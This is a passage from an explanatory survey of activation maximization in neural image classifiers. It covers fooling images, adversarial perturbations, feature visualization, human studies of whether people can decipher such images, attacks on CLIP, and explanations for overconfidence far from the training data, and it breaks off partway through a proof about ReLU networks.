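# Maximizing neural classifier outputs: fooling images, feature visualization and DeepDream

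## How a classifier scores an image, and how an image can be optimized

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. A trained classifier will score any picture, including an artificial one, so a researcher can also work backwards by choosing a label and searching for the picture that scores highest for it. This is called activation maximization.

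The resulting image depends on how restricted the search is. An unrestricted search tends to produce static or an unrecognizable abstract pattern, yet the classifier assigns it the chosen label with near certainty. Researchers call such pictures fooling images. If they restrict the search to pictures that resemble natural ones, they get images with visible dog faces or bell peppers. They use these images to study what a network responds to, a practice called feature visualization. DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, applies the same technique to an existing photograph.

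People also optimize against learned scorers other than image classifiers. For example, developers train language models against a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score text, and the training searches for text that scores highest.

### From pixels to confidence

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The number of different pictures that can be stored this way has more than 360,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of them are photographs, and almost all the rest look like static.

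A neural network turns this list into scores through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Early work on this subject usually used convolutional networks, in which a unit in the lower layers covers only a small patch of the picture and the same weights apply at every position. Units that share weights form a channel. One channel might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur, and another, deeper in the network, to fur. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in many of the early experiments, has 60 million weights and 650,000 units (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

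Engineers set those weights by training the network on labelled images. They measure how far the network's output falls short of the right label, then use backpropagation to compute efficiently how that error would change if each weight moved a little. They adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more images. The literature often uses two collections of labelled images, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 grey pixels, in ten classes. The version of ImageNet used for a 2012 competition has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds.

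The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class. Its activation is the logit of that class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in it.

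Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a picture produces the logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of cat is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. If the cat logit rises to 10 and the other two stay the same, the probability of cat rises to about 99.98%. It also rises to about 99.98% if the cat logit stays at 2 and the dog and truck logits both fall to −7. In the second case, the probability rises only because dog and truck score lower, and the evidence for a cat is no stronger than before.

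Confidence therefore depends on how far one logit is above the others, not on their overall level. The logits (2, 1, 0), (102, 101, 100) and (−98, −99, −100) give identical probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so an image that shows no cat, dog or truck still has the full 100% divided among those three classes. Adding more classes changes little. If 999 other classes tie, a logit about 16 points above them is enough for a confidence of 99.99%.

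These classifiers are discriminative models. They learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. A generative model represents the distribution of the data, for instance as the joint probability p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), and its p(x) could be used to flag an image as unlike anything in the training set.

### Turning training round

Training changes a network's weights and holds the images fixed, whereas activation maximization changes the image and holds the weights fixed. Neuroscientists had long searched for images that excite living cells. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), recounts how Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various pictures in the 1950s while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that edges at a particular angle made the cell fire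 strongly. They had to try one picture after another, but with an artificial network a researcher can compute how to change the picture to increase a neuron's activation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and, by their own account, were the first to use it. Write a(x) for the activation that the researcher wants to raise, as a function of the image x. The gradient ∂a/∂x is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which a rises as that pixel value increases. Backpropagation supplies it at about the cost of an ordinary training step. The rule for improving the image is then

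xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the image after t steps and ε is a small step size that the researcher picks by trial. One starts from random noise, a blank image or a photograph, applies the rule, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and stops when the activation is high enough or after a set number of steps.

Suppose an image has two pixels and its score is 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0) with ε = 0.1, one step of gradient ascent gives the image (0.3, −0.1) and a score of 1, and a second gives (0.6, −0.2) and a score of 2. The score keeps rising by 1 at every step unless the pixel values are limited. If the limit is on the overall magnitude of the image, the highest-scoring image is proportional to the weights (3, −1), so it is a picture of the weights themselves. Erhan and colleagues note that the same holds for units in the first layer of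 a real network. Deeper units are not linear, so their gradient differs from one image to the next, and gradient ascent can end at a local peak when there are higher ones elsewhere.

Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights. A cruder search needs only the scores. It changes the image at random, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Evolutionary algorithms refine this method, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used one to produce many of the fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

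### What one can maximize

The activation a(x) can be any number that the network computes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the usual choices:

- a single unit, at one position in the picture;
- a channel, at all positions at once, which is what they used for most of their own images;
- a whole layer, by way of the squares of all its activations (the DeepDream objective);
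- the logit of a class;
- the probability of a class, after softmax.

The objective can also combine several logits. For example, to study how a network tells an impala from a hartebeest, a similar antelope, one can optimize an image to raise the impala logit while lowering the hartebeest logit.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) believed they were the first to apply this method to ImageNet classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximized the logit rather than the probability because, as in the cat, dog and truck example, a search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the pictures were less striking. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but they were not sure that Simonyan's explanation was right. They thought it might simply be harder to optimize through the softmax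 function.

The algebra gives that second explanation some support. The gradient of a class probability is

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ · (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

and the factor pᵢ in front is the trouble. A random starting image may give the chosen class a probability of one in a thousand or much less, which shrinks every early step by the same factor, so that the search hardly moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor and leaves the peaks where they were, since a logarithm rises whenever its argument does. In their survey Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well in practice, while Olah and colleagues saw no improvement from an equivalent trick. Part of the disagreement may come from the help each search had. Nguyen's group searched with a learned model of natural images, and Olah and colleagues themselves say that with such a model the probability becomes a sensible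 thing to maximize.

Maximizing a logit also has a drawback, because the objective does not limit the logits of other classes. According to the survey, an image optimized for the hartebeest logit will probably also excite the impala unit, possibly more strongly. The classifier may therefore assign the image with the highest logit for a class to a different class. Maximizing confidence does not guarantee an especially high logit either. A claim about "the image that maximizes a class" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the researchers maximized the logit or the confidence.

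The basic method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, start from the same update rule and apply it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They also maximize logits, for the same reason as Simonyan. Like most later researchers, they add a regularizer, which steers the search towards natural-looking images.

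### What Erhan and colleagues found

Erhan and colleagues' more modest 2009 experiments used two kinds of network that learn from images without labels, a deep belief net and a stack of denoising autoencoders (networks that learn to restore corrupted inputs). These networks had no class scores to maximize, so the researchers maximized the activations of units in the second and third layers. They trained one set of networks on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits and another on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. After each step of optimizing an image, they rescaled it to the average magnitude of the training images, which prevents the runaway growth in the toy case.

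The researchers started the search nine times for each unit, from different random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and could easily have many peaks. Several third-layer units in the digit networks produced patterns the researchers called pseudo-digits, and units in the natural-image networks produced gratings and corners. When they fed each pattern back into the layer, it mostly excited the unit it came from.

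The patterns that Erhan and colleagues published for MNIST include negative pixel values, which no MNIST image has, and forcing the values to stay in the valid range made the results worse. Searches from different starting points settled on a single peak for patches of 12 × 12 pixels, but not for patches of 20 × 20. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of larger images. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of what a high-level unit responds to as images grew, though they were still hopeful about convolutional networks.

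A patch of 20 × 20 grey pixels is 400 numbers, and a colour image at the size given earlier has more than 370 times as many. A classifier trained on ImageNet scores such an image for each of a thousand named classes, so for the first time a person could compare the image found by the search with the thing it was supposed to depict. What does the highest-scoring image look like, and what can we learn from it about the classifier?

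## Fooling images: unrecognizable pictures classified with near certainty

The image that an ImageNet classifier scores highest for a label is often one that nobody would connect with that label. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues made coloured static that AlexNet labelled "robin" and an abstract pattern that it labelled "electric guitar", both with near certainty. They had hoped for recognizable pictures and had some reason to expect them.

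### Two ways to fool a classifier

A year earlier, researchers had fooled AlexNet by a different route. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a real photograph that the classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Write x for the photograph, with its pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, r for the change, l for the wrong label and f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to x. The task is to

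minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

where ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's error on the wrong label, and they tuned the weight to find a small change that still flipped the label.

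They found such a change for every picture and every network they tried. They got AlexNet to label a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a typical pixel value had moved by only 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought a classifier's accuracy down to zero. Random changes reduce accuracy much less. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right after the addition of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes them hardly readable.

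An adversarial perturbation changes a real picture so slightly that people see no difference, so the picture keeps its correct label, but the classifier gets it wrong. A fooling image starts as noise, a blank image or a generated pattern and can be changed by any amount. People cannot tell what the result shows, so none of the available labels is correct. Much of the literature calls both "adversarial images", so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other.

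### Breeding pictures for a thousand classes

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks that others had trained. One was a copy of AlexNet, whose top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. The other was LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassifies 0.94% of MNIST digits.

Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which searches for all the classes at once. It stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image, alters it at random and gives the result to the network. If the network assigns the new image a higher confidence for some class than that class's stored image, the new image replaces it. An image evolved for "bagel" can therefore become the best image for "pretzel" and continue evolving there. The researchers report that ordinary evolution towards one class at a time led to the same findings.

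The way the program stores an image determines what a random alteration can do to it. With a direct encoding, the program stores one number for each grey pixel, or three for each colour pixel, and changes each number independently. The first images are random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations (rounds of evolution).

With an indirect encoding, the program stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's position, (x, y), and returns its colour. Its units apply functions such as a sine or a bell curve, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture in an orderly way. Passing x through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing y through a sine repeats a motif from top to bottom. Evolution adjusts the network's weights and adds units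 over time, so the pictures start simple and become more elaborate.

The researchers hoped these pattern networks would produce recognizable images. People had already used them to breed pictures of recognizable objects on PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose which images reproduce. When Nguyen's group gave some of these pictures to an ImageNet classifier, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The encoding could therefore produce pictures that people could recognize and the classifier could label sensibly. The experiment used the classifier's score, instead of visitors' choices, to select which images reproduced.

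### What the searches found

Directly encoded images, which look like static, reached 99.99% confidence for every digit on the MNIST network in fewer than 50 generations. Pattern-encoded images reached the same confidence within a few generations. They contain more strokes, but people still cannot read them as digits. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding. Across 50 separate runs, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

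MNIST is a small dataset, so the researchers wondered whether LeNet had simply overfitted it. They repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which had a far larger training set. Direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations its median confidence over the thousand classes was 21.59%, though it still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many of its images scored 99.99% or more.

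For comparison, the same AlexNet network had a median confidence of 60.3% on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. The median was 86.7% for photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. An evolved pattern therefore typically scores about as high as a photograph that AlexNet labels correctly, so discarding low-confidence answers would not filter out the patterns.

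The third method was gradient ascent, which Erhan's group had used. The researchers started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, followed the gradient of the softmax probability, and showed results for 20 classes. The images reached 99.99% confidence and were mostly unrecognizable. A regularizer made them clearer but lowered confidence somewhat.

Gradient ascent and direct encoding both change pixels individually, but gradient ascent succeeded where evolution with direct encoding mostly failed. The median of 21.59% therefore probably reflects the weakness of random mutation in a space of almost 200,000 numbers more than any resistance in AlexNet. High-scoring static exists for many more than 45 classes, but random mutation rarely finds it.

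According to the researchers, evolution could instead have stalled at low scores, or the network could have spread its confidence over many classes. Evolution could also have produced nearly identical images for every class, since Szegedy's group had needed only a small change to an image to switch its label. The researchers' leading explanation for the actual result is that a discriminative model assigns each class a region much larger than the one its training examples occupy.

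### What the patterns have in common with their labels

Many of the pattern-encoded images contain some features of their assigned class. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. Someone who knows the label can often see why the network assigned it. An image can get a high confidence score with only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999, so the search doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the object.

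A few evolved images look like the objects they are classified as, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a monarch butterfly. The researchers also entered some of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions. The jury accepted the work and gave it an award.

Many fooling images repeat one motif. Pattern networks tend to produce repetition, so Nguyen's group tested whether it also raised the score. They removed some of the copies by hand, and in many cases the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to it. Simonyan's group had already seen many fox ears in an image found by gradient ascent. Nguyen's group argued that a network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should lose confidence when a picture has many pairs of ears. They concluded that these networks tend to learn low-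 and middle-level features and miss the global structure of objects. The removal test is modest evidence for this because the drops were small, and the high score for a repeating grid of buttons is stronger evidence.

Separate runs of evolution often found different patterns for the same class, so one network can be fooled on one label in many ways. Within a run, closely related classes usually ended up with similar images. For example, three kinds of lizard shared one design, and three kinds of small fluffy dog shared another.

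Evolution was least successful at producing high-confidence images for dogs and cats, which fill a large block of the ImageNet classes. The researchers offer two explanations. The network has seen more pictures of these animals, so it may have learned them less crudely. The softmax function may also be responsible, because an image must score high for Japanese spaniel and low for Blenheim spaniel to earn a confident label, and it is hard to find a pattern that separates the two. If the softmax explanation is right, the network could still be giving high logits to several breeds of dog for a picture that contains no dog, despite its lower confidence.

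### Other networks and attempted defences

A fooling image might depend on accidents of one network's training. To test this, Nguyen's group trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved images to fool one network, and showed them to the other. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand labels. On MNIST, which has only ten labels, the figure was 46.0%.

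High confidence carried over less well. Both networks gave at least 99% confidence to the same label for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images. Where the labels matched, the network used to evolve the image nearly always gave the higher score. Networks of different designs agreed on labels less often than networks of the same design. AlexNet assigned the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a newer and more accurate network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. This suggests that evolution found some patterns shared by networks trained on the same photographs and others specific to the network under attack.

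That suggests requiring several networks to agree as a defence. The researchers averaged the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a close relative of AlexNet, and evolved images against the average. After 4,000 generations the median score was 65.2%, and images for 231 of the 1,000 classes scored at least 90%. An average of 90% over three networks requires at least 70% from each, so for those classes all three agreed on a picture that people could not recognize.

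They also tried training networks to recognize fooling images. They evolved a set of these images, added them to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged set and evolved new images against that network. On MNIST they repeated this through 15 networks, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Each network learned to reject the old images, but evolution found new ones that fooled it. The median confidence of the new images dipped to 72.52% against the fourth network and 76.13% against the seventh, then was back at 99.15% against the fifteenth.

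Retraining had a different result on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of pictures in an ordinary class, and retrained the network once. The network's median confidence in new pattern-encoded images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its accuracy on real photographs did not drop. They suspect that pattern-encoded images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

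In a further test, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures, none of which it had seen before, in the "fooling" class. It had learned to detect the style of pattern-network images, including ones that people can easily recognize. This explains why new pattern-encoded images failed to fool it, but gives no reason to expect it to resist static made by gradient ascent, which has a different style.

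### Can people decipher the images?

Nguyen's group relied on their own judgment that their images were unrecognizable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told online volunteers about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. Five of their eight experiments used images from Nguyen's group, with about 200 people in each. Four of these used 48 pattern-encoded images. In the fifth, participants saw a label such as "robin", five photographs of robins and eight pieces of evolved static, and were asked to pick the piece that matched the label.

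Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was very high. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and reported the average share of images on which people chose the network's label. The table gives both measures.

| Task | Chance | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement |
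|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| "What is this?", same 48 labels | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |

The gap is widest for the tasks with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 images will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that a group of blindfolded participants would score about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments matched the network on 24 or more of the 48 images.

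Agreement also varied widely between images. People often matched the network's label on a few images, such as the chain-link fence, which looks like one. For about three quarters of the images, the label that people chose most often was different from the network's. Some above-chance agreement remained, and Dujmović's group suspected that people were using colour and texture to rule out unlikely labels.

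The researchers tested this with ten of the images and four labels for each. When the other three labels were drawn at random from the original set of 48, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%, when the researchers chose alternatives that shared the image's visible feature. For example, the network labels an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network gave its label more than 99% confidence even with all of those alternatives available.

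In another experiment they replaced some images with others that Nguyen's algorithm had evolved for the same classes, choosing those that a separate group of people had judged least like the class. Agreement then fell below chance, although the network was just as confident about the replacements. Agreement was near chance for images evolved against the MNIST network, and exactly at chance for those that looked like static.

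They also made their own static by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18, a later network, until the network classified each image with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw photographs of a class and had to choose which of three such images belonged to it. Overall they did no better than chance, and they did not do reliably better on any single image.

For the last experiment, the researchers picked 20 of 10,000 evolved images to which at least nine of ten ImageNet networks confidently gave the same label. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person who had to choose among four closely matched labels agreed only about 10% of the time. So, at least for these images, the networks share something that people don't.

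In some of these tests, the researchers deliberately chose confusable rival labels and the least convincing images, so the near-chance results show how low agreement can go, not how low it usually is. But the original tests were easy, since most random alternatives do not fit an orange curve at all. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that participants had recognized most of the images in the ordinary sense. They compared the task to noticing that a cloud looks like a dog, which is different from taking it for a dog. The two groups agree more on the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Many pattern-encoded images resemble their class enough for people to narrow down the options, but not enough for them to name it unprompted.

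The evolved static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment often has a small object-like patch near the middle, which may be why people could match it to labels. Static made by following gradients gave people no such clue. Zhou and Firestone had pointed out that some changes to an image may be too fine for human eyes, which would make them poor evidence about how people recognize objects. Dujmović's group replied that many attacks use plainly visible features, such as a changed colour or an odd pose. That is true of those attacks, but it does not settle whether the limits of eyesight explain why people failed to match the group's own static to labels.

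### CLIP and later vision models

AlexNet and LeNet are now historical, and many later systems build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them, so it needs no fixed list of classes. A score of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 means no relation, though in practice a picture and a fitting caption score only about 0.3.

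Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that matches many captions at once. Writing s(x, c) for CLIP's score for image x and caption c, they searched for the image that maximizes

min over k of s(x, cₖ)

where c₁, c₂, … are the target captions. Each step thus improves the caption that currently fits worst. They used ten captions that named famous paintings and their artists. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. An unrecognizable image that the researchers made by gradient descent from random noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten. CLIP therefore ranks it above the *Mona Lisa* as a match for "Mona Lisa", and above *Guernica* as a match for "Guernica".

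Unlike AlexNet, CLIP would give the ten titles nearly equal scores if it had to choose among them for this image. The image scores highest when CLIP compares different pictures with a single caption, as in an image search. Nguyen's group had speculated in 2014 that fooling images might mislead image-based search engines.

The effect extends beyond paintings. Freiberger and colleagues made a single image to target 25 ImageNet classes. It outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes and, on average, 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes. An evolutionary search without access to CLIP's weights reached 97.92% on the targeted classes. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models similarly trained on picture-caption pairs, were also vulnerable.

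Their defences had mixed success. CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, and the researchers suspected that this gap allowed some images to match captions better than any photograph can. When they shifted the two regions closer together, the share of photographs that the original fooling image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%. A new image optimized against the shifted model still outscored 63.2%. Retraining on MNIST had also stopped the old images from working without preventing new ones, but here the new ones were clearly weaker. A separate detector picked out altered images with 99.01% accuracy, but the researchers had not designed those images to evade it.

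In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized pixels directly against CLIP models and again got noise-like patterns. They obtained recognizable pictures from the same models only after changing how they represented the image. *SPOOF* (2025), the closest recent successor to the 2014 experiments, uses a simple hill climb that needs only the classifier's scores. It reports consistently high confidence from several classifiers for images that are almost empty.

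Attacks on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, usually start from real pictures. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for instance, an attacker with full access to the part of the model that processes images tries to alter a picture so that it looks unchanged to people but gets a different description. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested these models on corrupted real pictures and found that the confidence they express in words became much less reliable.

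No prominent study seems to have tested vision-language models on fooling images made from noise. The AlexNet results do not carry over directly, because AlexNet has to divide 100% probability among a thousand labels, whereas a vision-language model can answer that a picture is an abstract pattern. It is an open question how often current models would give that answer for an image optimized against them.

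## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Ordinary training adjusts a network only on labelled photographs. It sets no target scores for static or abstract patterns, so those scores depend on whatever function the network has learned. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why that function often gives high confidence to images far from the photographs. The explanations are compatible, and none covers every fooling image.

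### Every image falls in some class

An ImageNet classifier gives one of its 1,000 labels to every possible picture, so the classes divide up the whole space of pictures. Nguyen and colleagues based their leading explanation on this, proposing that a picture far from the boundaries of its class's region can score high without resembling the training examples.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by a single measurement t, which is about 1 for the cats in the training set and about −1 for the dogs. It gives cats the logit 2t and dogs the logit −2t. A typical cat gets a cat probability of 98.2%, and an object with t = 5, unlike any animal in the training set, gets 99.9999998%.

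Dividing the input space into class regions leaves space for fooling images, but the shape of the learned function determines whether the classifier is confident there. For example, a classifier could have logits that peak at t = 1 and t = −1 and fade to zero on either side. It would still assign the object at t = 5 to one of the two classes, but with a probability of about 50%.

### Discounting improbable images

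Nguyen's group suggested using a generative model to estimate an image's probability p(x), and discounting the classifier's confidence when p(x) is low. In 2014 no generative model worked well enough on ImageNet-sized images to test the idea.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) examined whether such models give a low p(x) to ordinary pictures unlike those they were trained on. They trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and so on, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured p(x) in bits per pixel value, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number was roughly 2³³⁰⁰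 times more probable under the model than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other families of generative model also gave house numbers a higher p(x), but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher p(x) than house numbers.

The foreign pictures that get a high p(x) tend to be simpler than the training data, as *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), offers a reason. In high dimensions, the most probable points are not the ones you typically draw. Take 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable point has every value at zero, but almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it. If zero stands for mid-grey, the most probable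 picture is a blank grey square, which sampling almost never produces. The paper therefore proposes checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts against the image. This caught the foreign pictures in several of the hard cases.

These experiments compared ordinary datasets, so they don't directly test p(x) against fooling images, though they give some reason for pessimism. A minimum p(x) would probably reject static, but many pattern-encoded images are simple, and these models overestimate p(x) for simple images. p(x) is also a learned function, so a search can raise it like any other.

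### A few distinguishing features are enough

As the "starfish" and "baseball" images showed, a classifier can be confident about a picture that has only the features that set a class apart. Suppose a colour combination and a curved outline are each 500 times as common in starfish photographs as in photographs of the other 999 classes, and that the two occur independently. The odds of "starfish" start at 1 to 999. The two features raise them to 500 × 500 / 999, or about 250 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%.

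That answer is right for a photograph from the same source as ImageNet, but wrong for a picture that a search has assembled from the two features and nothing else. A network that behaves this way can classify photographs very accurately, and the error appears only when the pictures don't come from a camera.

This account fits the pattern-encoded images well, including the fact that some of them fool several networks. It explains much less about static made by following gradients, which people could match to labels no better than chance. Either such static contains features that people cannot see, or something else raises the score. Later work on "non-robust features" relates to the first possibility.

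Researchers also disagree about how much the visible structure matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes it to the search procedure, arguing that a method built to draw regular patterns will produce them whether or not the network needs them. The search procedure is surely part of the cause, but removing repeated motifs often lowered the confidence, so the network was responding to them as well. The encoding limits which pictures the search can reach, and the network's features determine which of those get the highest confidence.

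### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had an explanation of their own, which they developed mainly for adversarial perturbations. They argued that neural networks are too linear. A linear score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction its weight favours, the score rises by

ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 of them. With an average weight of 0.01 and pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record, raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the class by more than 360 and takes a probability of 1% to about 79%. On a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, the same weights and the same change would add only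 0.03.

If a search for a fooling image starts from plain grey, it can change every pixel by half its range, which raises the same linear score by about 750.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. To test whether this makes classifiers confident far from their training data, they fed random noise to several classifiers. They called such inputs "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that a person would not put in any of the categories, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

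| Classifier | Data | Noise inputs counted as errors | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network (maxout) | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Same, with a separate yes-or-no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Single-layer linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional network (maxout) | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

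The single-layer classifier failed too, so depth is not the cause. An RBF (radial basis function) network, whose units respond only near particular stored points, made no errors. Its logits fade with distance, like those of the cat and dog classifier. But RBF units do not handle ordinary variation in pictures, and when Goodfellow's group tried to build deep networks with similar properties, they could not train them to low error.

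In these tests, the networks assigned noise to the classes very unevenly. The MNIST network labelled 45.3% of its errors as 5 and none as 8. To produce an input that a network would assign to a chosen class, the researchers started from a random point and took one step along the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that producing such inputs didn't require thousands of generations of evolution, except perhaps on ImageNet.

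The noise was an extreme input, however. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the researchers drew their noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its values were outside that range and could not appear in any MNIST image.

Critics have also objected that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly and that have no adversarial examples. The usual method for making one turns an image into a genuine member of the other class. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how close the classification boundary lies to the data, whatever the number of dimensions.

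The disagreement is about how large the shift is compared with the correct class's lead. A shift of 5.9 is large if the correct class normally leads by 5, and trivial if it leads by 500. If the real difference between two classes is spread over all the pixels and aligned with the weights, the lead grows with the number of pixels, as the shift does. High dimension therefore makes a classifier easy to fool only if its weights are spread over many pixel directions in which photographs of the classes barely differ. Goodfellow's sum does not explain why training would produce such weights.

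### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved part of this argument for networks built from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They showed that multiplying almost any input x by a larger and larger number α makes the network's confidence in some class tend to 1.

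The proof is short. As long as the same units stay switched on, a ReLU network does nothing but multiply by constants and add, so each logit is a linear function of the input:

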